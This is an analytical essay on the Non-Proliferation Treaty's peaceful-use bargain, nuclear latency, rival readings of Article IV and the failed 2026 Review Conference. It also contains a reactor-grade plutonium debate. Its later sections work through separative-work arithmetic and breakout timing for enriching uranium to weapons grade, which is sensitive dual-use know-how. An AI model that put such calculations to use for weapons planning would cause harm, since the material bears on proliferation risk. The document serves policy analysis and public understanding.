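# The Non-Proliferation Treaty's peaceful-use bargain and nuclear latency

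## Nuclear fuel, nuclear weapons and what the treaty exchanges

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It dates from 1968 and has been in force since 1970. Five of its members count as nuclear-weapon states. All the others, the non-nuclear-weapon states, promise never to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. This is the treaty's peaceful-use bargain. But some of the plants that make or recycle fuel for power stations can also make the material for a bomb, so a state can come close to building a weapon while keeping its promise. Scholars call that capacity nuclear latency.

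### Fission

Nuclear reactors and bombs use the same reaction. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Materials that can sustain this chain reaction are called fissile. *What are fissile materials?*, a primer from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), identifies uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the most important for both energy and weapons. The number after each name is the total number of protons and neutrons in the nucleus, and atoms of the same element that differ in this number are called isotopes. Uranium-235 occurs in nature, but plutonium-239 for practical purposes does not, so anyone who wants it has to make it in a reactor.

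The two uses differ in the rate of the reaction. Reactor operators keep the reaction at a level where each fission causes, on average, exactly one more, so heat is released steadily. In a bomb, each fission causes more than one, and the reaction grows exponentially. If every fission caused two more, about 10²⁴ nuclei would be splitting at once after 80 doublings, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Each doubling takes about ten billionths of a second, so the whole sequence would take less than a millionth of a second.

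According to the National Academies' *Physics and Technology of Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, growth of this kind depends on fast neutrons and on having enough material, pure enough and in the right shape. Ordinary power-reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb because most of its uranium is the wrong isotope. Every type of nuclear weapon, from the simplest fission device to a modern thermonuclear one, needs material that meets these requirements. The usual choices are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, according to Friess, Kütt and colleagues in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, in *Fissile materials*, call access to such material the main technical barrier between a state and a nuclear weapon. A state also needs a working design, precise explosives and some means of delivery, but it cannot build a bomb without fissile material.

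### Enrichment and reprocessing

The fuel cycle is the series of steps that turns uranium ore into reactor fuel and handles the fuel after use. Miners extract the ore, and chemical plants purify the uranium and convert it to a gas. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, and a fabrication plant turns the product into fuel rods. After some years in a reactor, the used fuel goes into storage or to a reprocessing plant. Two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, can produce material for bombs.

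Enrichment is necessary because natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two isotopes have almost identical chemical and physical properties, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* identifies the expense and difficulty of separating them as the main obstacle to making uranium for weapons. Most modern plants spin uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges, each of which uses the slight difference in mass to raise the share of uranium-235 a little. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both, and enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the separation effort needed to reach weapons grade.

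The plutonium route starts inside the reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and decays within days into plutonium-239, so every reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium. This plutonium is hard to get at initially because the used fuel containing it is dangerously radioactive. In reprocessing, workers behind heavy shielding chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and chemically separate out the plutonium and leftover uranium. Civilian programs do this because both can go into new fuel.

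The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up in it. Weapons designers want little of this isotope. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) puts weapons-grade plutonium at less than 7 percent plutonium-240 and reactor-grade at 19 percent or more.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses the term "significant quantity" for the approximate amount of nuclear material at which nobody can exclude the possibility of a bomb. An IAEA glossary, available from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives this as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20 percent or above. Below 20 percent, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, since a bomb-maker would have to enrich the uranium further. These quantities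 allow for losses in conversion and manufacture, and they are a guide for inspectors rather than a physical minimum. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advanced weapons programme can manage with as little as 3.5 kg of plutonium.

A state's access to bomb material therefore depends heavily on which parts of the fuel cycle it owns. A state that buys enriched fuel abroad and stores or returns it after use can run a large fleet of nuclear power stations and still have no ready way to obtain bomb material. Its own enrichment or reprocessing plant would give it one. Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses, so owning one does not show what the state intends to do with it.

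### The treaty's articles

The NPT's negotiators did not address this difference. The text, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles, none of which contains the word "enrichment" or "reprocessing". Seven of the articles contain the main terms of the exchange.

| Article | Content |
| --- | --- |
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire them. |
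| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire such weapons or devices, or seek help in making them. |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspection) on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, and no party may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to them without safeguards on the material. |
| IV | All parties have an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes in conformity with Articles I and II, and undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. |
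| V | Non-nuclear-weapon states are to share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excludes the cost of research and development. |
| VI | All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. |
| X | A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. |

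A non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to acquire nuclear weapons under Article II and accepts inspections under Article III. In return, it receives the right to peaceful nuclear energy and access to nuclear trade under Article IV, the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions under Article V, and an undertaking on disarmament under Article VI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2024) calls this arrangement a "Grand Bargain". The peaceful-use bargain is the part that concerns civilian technology. Governments disagree over both this part and disarmament, and each dispute worsens the other, but disarmament does not affect how close a reactor programme brings a state to a bomb.

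Article II prohibits non-nuclear-weapon states from making or acquiring nuclear explosive devices, but no clause prohibits them from being able to make one. The treaty also doesn't define "manufacture", which leaves unclear when preparation becomes a breach. Article III doesn't forbid this ability either. It aims to prevent "diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses" to weapons, so inspectors look for missing or undeclared material, and a declared enrichment plant passes if all its uranium is accounted for. The article also requires inspectors to avoid hampering the parties' economic and technological development, and explicitly mentions trade in equipment for processing and producing nuclear material. Governments have disputed for decades whether Article IV therefore gives every party a right to enrichment and reprocessing.

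Article V, unlike Article IV, separates a service from the means of providing it. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear detonations. A device for that purpose is in effect a bomb, so Articles I and II cover "other nuclear explosive devices" along with weapons. Under Article V a non-nuclear-weapon state could benefit from an explosion but could not own the device.

The remaining articles are mostly procedural, but two have had large consequences. Article VIII requires an amendment to be approved by a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Any one of these states can block a change, which probably explains why governments unhappy with Article IV have tried to work around the text rather than rewrite it. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded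 a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

### Who is in and who is out

Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify as nuclear-weapon states under that cutoff date. A state that tested later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, after giving up its arsenal. India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed outside the treaty. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel has never denied having them. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) rates all three as unlikely to join soon. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has not joined either.

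North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but the other parties have never agreed on whether it has legally left. Nearly every state in the world belongs to the treaty, but the exact count depends on whether North Korea is included. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea, and the UN uses 191.

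The treaty originally had a term of twenty-five years, after which the parties were to decide its future. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. They meet about every five years to review how it is working, and the May 2026 meeting was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The last attempts at agreement broke down over Iran, which may itself leave the treaty. Iran's foreign ministry said in October 2026 that the country would honour its obligations for as long as it remained a member, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. By mid-November members of its parliament were debating an exit, as Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

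### Latency and hedging

Nuclear latency is a state's capacity to build nuclear weapons, whatever its intentions. It comes in degrees. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a *Texas National Security Review* article about Iran's conduct from 2023 to 2025, places a country with a uranium mine and a small research reactor near the bottom of the scale. A country with large enrichment or reprocessing plants, experts in the relevant explosives, and missiles that could carry a warhead is near the top. A threshold state is one that could build a bomb soon after deciding to, although analysts have never agreed on where the threshold lies.

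A hedging state deliberately keeps or builds the capacity to make a nuclear weapon as an option, but stops short of making one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* quotes the scholars Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran, who call hedging "latency with intent".

Two states could have identical enrichment plants, with the same number of centrifuges, the same stock of uranium enriched to 4 percent, and the same inspectors on the same schedule. One government might have built its plant because it distrusts foreign fuel suppliers, and would close it if it found a cheap and dependable supply. The other might run its plant at a loss because ministers want to be able to build a bomb within a year if a neighbour does. The two states have the same latency, but only the second is hedging. Inspectors' measurements would be the same in both countries, so evidence of the difference would have to come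 from elsewhere, such as cabinet papers, warhead research, or a plant far larger than the country's reactors could justify. The first government might also start hedging after an election or a war, without any change to its plant.

Neither state has broken Article II, since neither has made a weapon. Scholars disagree about why a government would choose to stop at this point and whether doing so makes it safer. The proposed benefits include prestige, bargaining power and some deterrence, but an adversary may attack before the government has a bomb.

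### Tool AI and AI agents

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence draw a similar line between permitted and forbidden technology. They would permit tool AI, for its benefits in science and medicine, and prohibit AI agents, or at least the most capable ones. A tool AI answers, predicts or designs on request and does not act on its own to pursue goals. An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, such as finding a fault in a company's software, writing the repair and installing it. A developer can often turn a tool AI into an agent by adding software around it, so, as with nuclear technology under the NPT, having the permitted system may bring its owner close to having the prohibited one.

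## What Article IV promises and how governments read it

### Atoms for Peace

The offer in Article IV predates the treaty by about fifteen years. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that other countries would eventually learn what the few nuclear powers knew. He proposed that those powers hand over some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and electricity generation. He said one benefit was that this material would no longer be available for American or Soviet bombs.

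The store never held much, and Atoms for Peace, as the policy became known, turned into a programme of exports and training instead. The IAEA opened in 1957 with a statutory mandate to spread the civilian uses of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that nobody used its help for military ends. The United States signed cooperation agreements with dozens of governments, helped them buy research reactors and trained their scientists. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, several governments published work they had kept secret, including some of the chemistry of reprocessing. That same year, however, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission called Atoms for Peace a threat to peace, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1954-1968* (2019).

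### What the non-nuclear states asked for

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft treaty in 1965. Both drafts aimed to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and neither had an article on civilian energy. Most of the bargaining then took place in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen nations co-chaired by the American and Soviet delegates. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, usually led the American side, according to a declassified history from the U.S. State Department (2018). Japan wanted to join the committee, and the Americans tried to persuade the Soviets to agree, but Japan had no seat until 1969, when the treaty was already finished. West Germany had no seat either, so two of the countries with the most to lose commercially had to press their case from outside the committee.

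West Germany worried mainly about its industry. Its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, wanted assurance that the treaty would not hold back civilian research and exports, and German firms feared that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets. Italy shared some of these concerns, and in 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers regularly transfer agreed quantities of fissile material to states without nuclear weapons for peaceful use. This was close to Eisenhower's original scheme. Japan asked for inspections no more burdensome than those in Western Europe. It signed the treaty in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after negotiating a safeguards agreement on comparable terms.

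Western Europe already had its own inspectorate, Euratom, whose members included Italy and West Germany. U.S. State Department records show that Foster told the Soviet negotiators the treaty must let Euratom safeguards continue and that a transition period was essential. According to the same records, the Soviets preferred the word "activities" for what inspectors should cover, since IAEA inspectors dealt with facilities as well as materials. Foster answered that it was the materials that could go into bombs, and that his wording would still let inspectors into the places where operators used or stored them.

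The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* documents the long negotiation of Article III, the treaty's inspection provision, which American officials considered a key element in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. To answer the complaint that inspection would burden only the non-nuclear states' industries, President Lyndon Johnson offered on 2 December 1967 to accept IAEA safeguards on all American nuclear facilities except those directly related to national security, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian.

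Mexico spoke for a different group, the developing countries that had little nuclear industry to protect, and wanted assistance to be a duty. Article IV of the joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 offered only a right to take part in the exchange of information. In September Mexico proposed requiring states to contribute to civilian nuclear development elsewhere, according to their ability. The American and Soviet co-chairmen adopted part of this in January 1968, in softer wording. In May, after the General Assembly had debated the text, they added equipment and materials to the exchange and mentioned the needs of the developing world. Non-nuclear states therefore gained a good deal between the first drafts and the last, but the text never guaranteed them a fixed amount of assistance.

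### The wording of the two paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of Article IV is a saving clause, under which nothing in the treaty is to affect the "inalienable right" of all parties to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The clause presupposes that states already have this right as part of their sovereignty. The word "inalienable" has less practical effect than it sounds, because a state can still promise in a separate agreement not to exercise part of the right.

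Article IV recognizes the parties' right to develop "research, production and use" of nuclear energy. Grammatically, "production" refers to energy, and the phrase does not mention fuel. But reactors need fuel to produce energy, so governments that want enrichment plants read "production" to include making fuel. The parties hold the right "without discrimination", a phrase that developing states quote when they object to suppliers selling a technology to one party and refusing it to another.

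The paragraph then limits the right to activities that conform with Articles I and II. For a non-nuclear-weapon state, the extent of the right therefore depends mainly on the word "manufacture" in Article II, which the treaty does not define. The paragraph does not mention Article III, so on a literal reading, a state that breaks its inspection agreement without making a weapon has breached the treaty but kept its Article IV right. The United States and its allies have never accepted this reading.

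Under paragraph 2, all parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and have a right to take part in it. Facilitating an exchange requires less than supplying something, and the paragraph does not define what is possible or specify who decides. A supplier can therefore argue that a sale is not "possible" if it would bring a state closer to a bomb. Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing civilian applications, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states. The word "shall" makes this an obligation, but the paragraph sets no quantity or deadline and names no recipient, so it would be very hard to prove that any one supplier had broken it.

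### Whether the right includes enrichment and reprocessing

This argument mixes up whether a state may build its own enrichment or reprocessing plant without breaking the treaty with whether anyone else has to help. The treaty could allow a state to build the plant without obliging others to assist.

Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, takes a broad view of both. In *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011), he argues that civilian energy, non-proliferation and disarmament are equal parts of the treaty, and that the nuclear-weapon states have wrongly subordinated the other two to non-proliferation. Because paragraph 1 makes no exception for particular technologies, he reads the right as covering the whole fuel cycle, within the limits set by Articles I and II. He also reads paragraph 2 as imposing a legal duty on suppliers. Jalil recounts in *Iran's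 Nuclear Program* that Iran has long defended its enrichment programme as an exercise of the "inalienable right".

The treaty's text supports this position, since enrichment and reprocessing were familiar technologies in 1968 and negotiators could have written an exclusion if they wanted one. The drafting history gives less support to a duty to supply. Henry Sokolski, an American non-proliferation analyst, has pointed out that Spain, Romania, Brazil and Mexico all tried to make suppliers share the entire technology of nuclear power, including fuel-making, and that the other negotiators refused. Sokolski takes this as evidence that Article IV contains no right to make nuclear fuel. The evidence doesn't establish that, because the rejected proposals concerned what suppliers must share, and negotiators could refuse to promise help with a fuel-making plant while leaving states free to build one.

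In July 1968, while the Senate Foreign Relations Committee was considering the treaty, William Foster gave the most useful evidence on what it leaves states free to build. Asked what counted as "manufacture", he said no general formula could deal with every case and gave examples instead of a complete definition. Building a prototype explosive device would be manufacture, and so would producing components that had no other use. He said that uranium enrichment, stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme, plutonium-fuelled reactors and research on plutonium metal would not breach Article II, so long as they were under safeguards.

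Foster's answer supports a right to enrich and reprocess on the condition that a state's purpose is peaceful and inspectors have access. He added that facts showing an intention to acquire a bomb would tend to show a breach, and that safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle the matter. When West Germany signed in 1969, it declared its understanding that nobody could forbid a civilian activity, or refuse a transfer, merely by alleging that it might serve to make weapons. The two statements agree that the capacity to make bomb material is not in itself a breach. They differ in emphasis, since Foster left room for inferences from conduct and the Germans were trying to rule out inferences from capacity alone.

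Christopher Ford, who represented the United States in NPT diplomacy under George W. Bush, defends a much narrower right. In *Nuclear Technology Rights and Wrongs* (2010), he argues that Article IV does not entitle states to any particular technology. He reasons that the treaty exists to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so states should not interpret Article IV in a way that defeats the other articles. In his view, the promise of peaceful cooperation depends on whether inspectors can safeguard a technology effectively. It need not extend to a plant that a state could turn to weapons use before anyone had time to respond.

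This reading is persuasive about what suppliers owe, since "fullest possible" leaves them a great deal of discretion and the failed amendments support the same conclusion. It is harder to reconcile with the evidence on what a state may build for itself, because Foster specifically named uranium enrichment and decades of practice also count against it. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all run enrichment plants under safeguards as non-nuclear-weapon states, and other parties have not generally treated those plants as violations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the usual rules for interpreting treaties, the parties' later practice counts if it shows their agreement on what the treaty means.

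Reading Article IV as a conditional right fits the text, the testimony and the practice best. The weakness of this reading is that it depends on a programme's purpose, which inspectors cannot measure and which the treaty gives no court or other body the job of judging. A right under Article IV also does not protect a programme from all other legal obligations. In 2006, the UN Security Council used its powers under the UN Charter to require Iran to suspend enrichment.

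### What the parties agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010

The parties have returned to Article IV at their review conferences without choosing between these positions. When they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they also adopted a decision on principles and objectives that attached "particular importance" to the inalienable right but described it as subject to Articles I, II and III. The 2000 final document cited the same three articles. Adding Article III weakens the argument that a state can violate its safeguards and keep its Article IV right untouched, because a later agreement among the parties can guide how the treaty is interpreted. Both documents are political, however, and did not amend the treaty. The agenda for the 2026 conference returned to the treaty's own formula of Articles I and II (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

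The treaty's parties have also adopted language that helps supporters of national fuel-cycle programmes. In 2000 they confirmed that each country's choices in peaceful nuclear energy, including its "fuel-cycle policies", should be respected, and they repeated this in the 2010 action plan. That language is difficult to reconcile with the claim that enrichment falls outside Article IV altogether, though respecting a country's policy does not oblige others to sell it the equipment.

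The 1995 decision called for new nuclear supply arrangements to require IAEA safeguards on all of the recipient's nuclear material. It also called for preferential treatment for the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states, especially developing countries. Governments still dispute whether suppliers have honored these terms.

### What the IAEA delivers

In most developing countries, Article IV leads to hospital projects more often than power stations. Through its technical cooperation programme, the IAEA provides training, expert visits and equipment to governments that request them. Projects include radiotherapy for cancer, the use of radiation to breed hardier crops or sterilise insect pests, and isotope measurements that help to trace groundwater. By May 2024, 146 IAEA member states had taken part, including 35 of the least developed countries, according to *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024),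 a working paper by the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly European governments with Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

The programme reaches many countries, but these figures don't show how much each one receives. Its main fund had a target of roughly €90 million a year for all of them in the early 2020s. Members pay into it voluntarily, whereas most of the money for inspections comes from compulsory dues. Developing states have complained about this difference for decades and ask for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable".

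They also complain that suppliers withhold technology. The Non-Aligned Movement, the largest grouping of developing countries in the treaty, regards export restrictions beyond the treaty's requirements as a breach of the promise in paragraph 2. The number of countries with IAEA projects does little to answer this complaint, because a project such as a cancer clinic does not replace enrichment equipment that a supplier has refused to provide. But very few of the complaining governments have tried to build an enrichment plant. Most object to a permanent division between countries that may be trusted with the technology and countries that may not.

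Technical cooperation also fits poorly with the idea of an exchange, because a state can receive it without renouncing nuclear weapons. The IAEA provides it to its own members whether or not they belong to the NPT, including nuclear-armed Pakistan. The 1995 language on preferential treatment was partly an attempt to restore the link between renunciation and assistance.

From the other side, an InDepthNews commentary on the 2022 review conference objected to what it called the "hyperbolic promotion" of peaceful uses by the IAEA and most governments, with or without nuclear weapons.

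### The 2026 Review Conference

Peaceful uses had been one of the easier subjects at review conferences. The Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference* reports that this had begun to change by 2022, when the subject took up much of the debate alongside non-proliferation. Most states still welcomed the first draft of the 2026 outcome document for its paragraphs on cooperation to widen access to peaceful nuclear energy and its support for IAEA safeguards, according to the Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

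The trouble came from the related question of whether a state that accepts inspections can expect its facilities to be safe from attack. The United States and Israel had bombed safeguarded Iranian sites in 2025 and 2026. In its papers for the conference, Iran invoked Article IV and argued that such attacks violate the logic of the treaty, according to *War on Iran eroding nuclear non-proliferation* (Samuel, 2026). Samuel, a former envoy of the African Commission on Nuclear Energy, wrote that one can see the appeal of Iran's case to other non-nuclear states without accepting all of it. He also urged the parties to remind Washington that the NPT does not require zero enrichment, which is correct under both the broad and the conditional views of the right.

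The first draft expressed grave concern at the attacks on Iranian facilities. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, removed that reference in the next version, to Iran's displeasure. The final draft kept a section on peaceful uses and general language against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. According to the United Nations account, however, it dropped the IAEA's safety principles for the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine.

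Viet also changed his treatment of Iran's own conduct. A late revision dropped earlier support for a diplomatic solution and added that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026). This sentence was still in brackets on the last day, meaning it had not been agreed. The full paragraph, reprinted in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), concerns compliance and safeguards and does not mention enrichment or Article IV. The American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of the condemnation of the attacks, according to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

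Review conferences work by consensus, so one objector can block a text. Viet could have put the draft forward and made somebody block it in public, but on 22 May he announced that no agreement could be reached and withheld it. Observers disagree about how far the Iran paragraph was to blame. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes a deadlock over a single regional issue. Elbahtimy thinks that other unresolved differences could also have blocked the draft, and that by then many of the treaty's usual supporters had stopped caring whether it passed. According to Flatoff and Kimball, Viet told reporters that more than one section had caused difficulties, but called the Iran wording "a very important reason" for the impasse.

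The failure did not change the treaty's obligations, and the 2010 action plan remains the last text on Article IV that a review conference has adopted. The next review conference is in 2031.

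## How far civilian nuclear material is from a bomb

A right to enrich uranium matters partly because reactor fuel is not far from bomb material. The distance is the effort needed to turn one into the other, which for uranium is simple to calculate.

### Why most of the enrichment work comes early

Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. Enrichment removes uranium-238 while keeping as much uranium-235 as possible. A plant that lost no uranium-235 would have to remove about 840 of the uranium-238 atoms, or some 85 percent, to reach 4.5 percent uranium-235, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. Reaching 90 percent would mean removing nearly all of the remaining 150 or so.

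The count is rough, because a real plant loses some uranium-235 and because some separations take more effort per atom than others. Engineers use the separative work unit (SWU), which Urenco's *SWU Calculator*, an online tool from the European enrichment company, describes as the standard measure of the effort of separating the two isotopes. The idea behind it comes from the physicist Paul Dirac, who took up the problem in 1941. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains, a centrifuge filled with one pure isotope separates nothing, though it runs exactly as it would with a mixture. The change in enrichment is therefore a poor way to rate a machine, since it depends on what goes in. Dirac gave each gas a value that depends on its composition, and rated a machine by the value it added. If a fraction x of the uranium is uranium-235, the value of one kilogram is

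V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises without limit as the uranium approaches purity in either one. Value in this sense is unrelated to usefulness. A kilogram of natural uranium has a value of 4.87 and a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent only 1.76, because natural uranium is already close to pure uranium-238.

An enrichment plant takes in feed (F kilograms) and puts out product (P) and a depleted remainder called tails (W). MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) sets out the two balances that must hold, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235. With f, p and w as the fractions of uranium-235 in the three streams, they are F = P + W and Ff = Pp + Ww. The separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

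SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

The result is in kilograms. In an ideal plant, it is proportional to the total flow of gas, and so to the energy and equipment needed.

The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 corresponds to 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Making this from natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235), with 0.3 percent left in the tails, takes about 6,060 kg of feed and produces about 6,035 kg of tails. The separative work is the product term plus the tails term minus the feed term, or 49 + 34,830 − 29,520, which is roughly 5,360 SWU. Starting with richer material takes much less separative work.

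| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in tails | Starting uranium needed | Work to make 27.8 kg at 90 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium, 0.711 percent | 0.3 percent | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU |
| Reactor fuel, 4.5 percent | 0.711 percent | 655 kg | 1,280 SWU |
| 20 percent | 4.5 percent | 153 kg | 270 SWU |
| 60 percent | 4.5 percent | 43 kg | 87 SWU |

Making the 655 kg of reactor fuel in the second row takes about 4,080 SWU. Adding the remaining 1,280 gives 5,360 again, because the tails of the second stage are natural uranium and can be reused as feed. So about 76 percent of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade. At 20 percent, where the IAEA's category of highly enriched uranium begins, about a twentieth of the work remains. At 60 percent, the level Iran reached in 2021, less than 2 percent remains. The last two rows are slightly favorable to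 the operator because they assume tails at 4.5 percent, which saves work but leaves behind a lot of useful uranium-235. A government in a hurry would probably accept that loss.

Civilian enrichment plants are also very large compared with what a bomb requires. MIT gives the example of 20 tonnes of 3 percent fuel, roughly a year's supply for one big power reactor, which takes about 4.4 SWU per kilogram to produce. The total is 88,000 SWU, or sixteen times the work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium from natural uranium. In theory, the same plant could enrich enough for a bomb in about three weeks from natural uranium, or in five or six days from 4.5 percent fuel. In practice it would take longer, because the operators would have to rearrange centrifuges set up for low enrichment or pass the uranium through them repeatedly. The IAEA takes such changes into account when it sets its inspection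 deadlines. A plant one-sixteenth the size could not keep a single large reactor in fuel, but it could still enrich enough uranium for about one bomb a year.

### From used fuel to plutonium metal

Reprocessing brings plutonium much closer to use in a weapon in one step, whereas enrichment brings uranium closer gradually. Used fuel from an ordinary power reactor is about 1 percent plutonium, so a reactor that discharges 20 tonnes a year produces about 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities. A bomb-maker cannot use any of it until a reprocessing plant has separated it from the radioactive fuel. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can be separated chemically, without the many repeated stages that enrichment requires. The plutonium usually leaves the plant as an oxide, which a state would still have to convert to metal for a bomb, but this is much less work than the separation.

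A country with thousands of tonnes of used fuel but no reprocessing plant is further from a bomb than one with a few dozen kilograms of separated plutonium in storage. The usual example of a country with separated plutonium is Japan, which has tonnes of it.

### Whether reactor-grade plutonium makes usable weapons

Plutonium that has spent years in a power reactor contains a good deal of plutonium-240, and specialists have argued for half a century about whether a state could make bombs from it. The US government holds that it could. According to the Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), "virtually any combination" of plutonium isotopes can be used in a bomb, and the only realistic exception is nearly pure plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons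 Plutonium* has the same wording.

The department concedes that reactor-grade plutonium is less convenient to use than weapons-grade plutonium. Its plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, which can start the chain reaction too early and shrink the explosion. It also gives off more heat and exposes workers to more radiation, but the department considers both problems manageable. The department claims that even in the worst case, an early start would leave a simple device with a yield of about one kiloton or a few, and that a one-kiloton bomb would have roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb's radius of destruction. It adds that advanced nuclear-weapon states could make weapons from reactor-grade plutonium that perform about as well as their usual ones.

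In 1977 the United States revealed that it had successfully exploded a device containing reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and in 1994 it released a little more information. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...*, writes that the details of this test have caused some of the worst controversy because so few facts are public. The government has said that the explosion took place underground in Nevada and yielded less than 20 kilotons, but these facts don't establish how much plutonium-240 the device contained.

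Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, thinks the plutonium used in the 1962 nuclear test contained too little plutonium-240 to show that today's reactor-grade material would work in a bomb. In *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling*, Pellaud (2002) puts the share at around 12 percent, because the plutonium came from Britain, whose reactors at the time discharged their fuel too early to produce what specialists now call reactor-grade. Until the 1970s "reactor-grade" covered everything above 7 percent, so the label could have been correct in 1962 but misleading by the time the public heard it. Pellaud calls plutonium like that used in the test "practically usable" in an explosive device. He calls today's reactor-grade material, which he defines as 18 to 30 percent plutonium-240, only "conceivably usable", and he considers plutonium that has been through a reactor a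 second time practically unusable. He wants inspectors to sort plutonium into three categories and concentrate on the better grades. Current international rules require equal safeguards for all plutonium except material that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238.

The physicist Alexander DeVolpi applies a stricter test, counting a material as usable in weapons only if a state can manufacture it, test it in the field and produce it for a military arsenal. He says lower-grade plutonium has never met that standard. He also says the dispute is about semantics, which seems right. Pellaud accepts that a state with the necessary skills could in principle make a crude explosive from reactor-grade plutonium, though he thinks it would be considerably difficult in practice. The Department of Energy acknowledges that every state with plutonium weapons chose to make weapons-grade material for them. In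 the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade lower-grade plutonium.

Those choices show what governments prefer when they have time and alternatives. They are weaker evidence of what a government with a large civilian stock would do if it had neither, which is the case that matters for latency. The Department of Energy has the stronger argument about that case, since its critics mostly show that the bomb would be poor and troublesome to build. But outsiders can't check much of this. Pellaud quotes Robert Dautray, a leading figure in the French weapons programme, who complained that expert reports on the subject cite one another and never supply the evidence. The department's own text cites a secret Livermore laboratory study.

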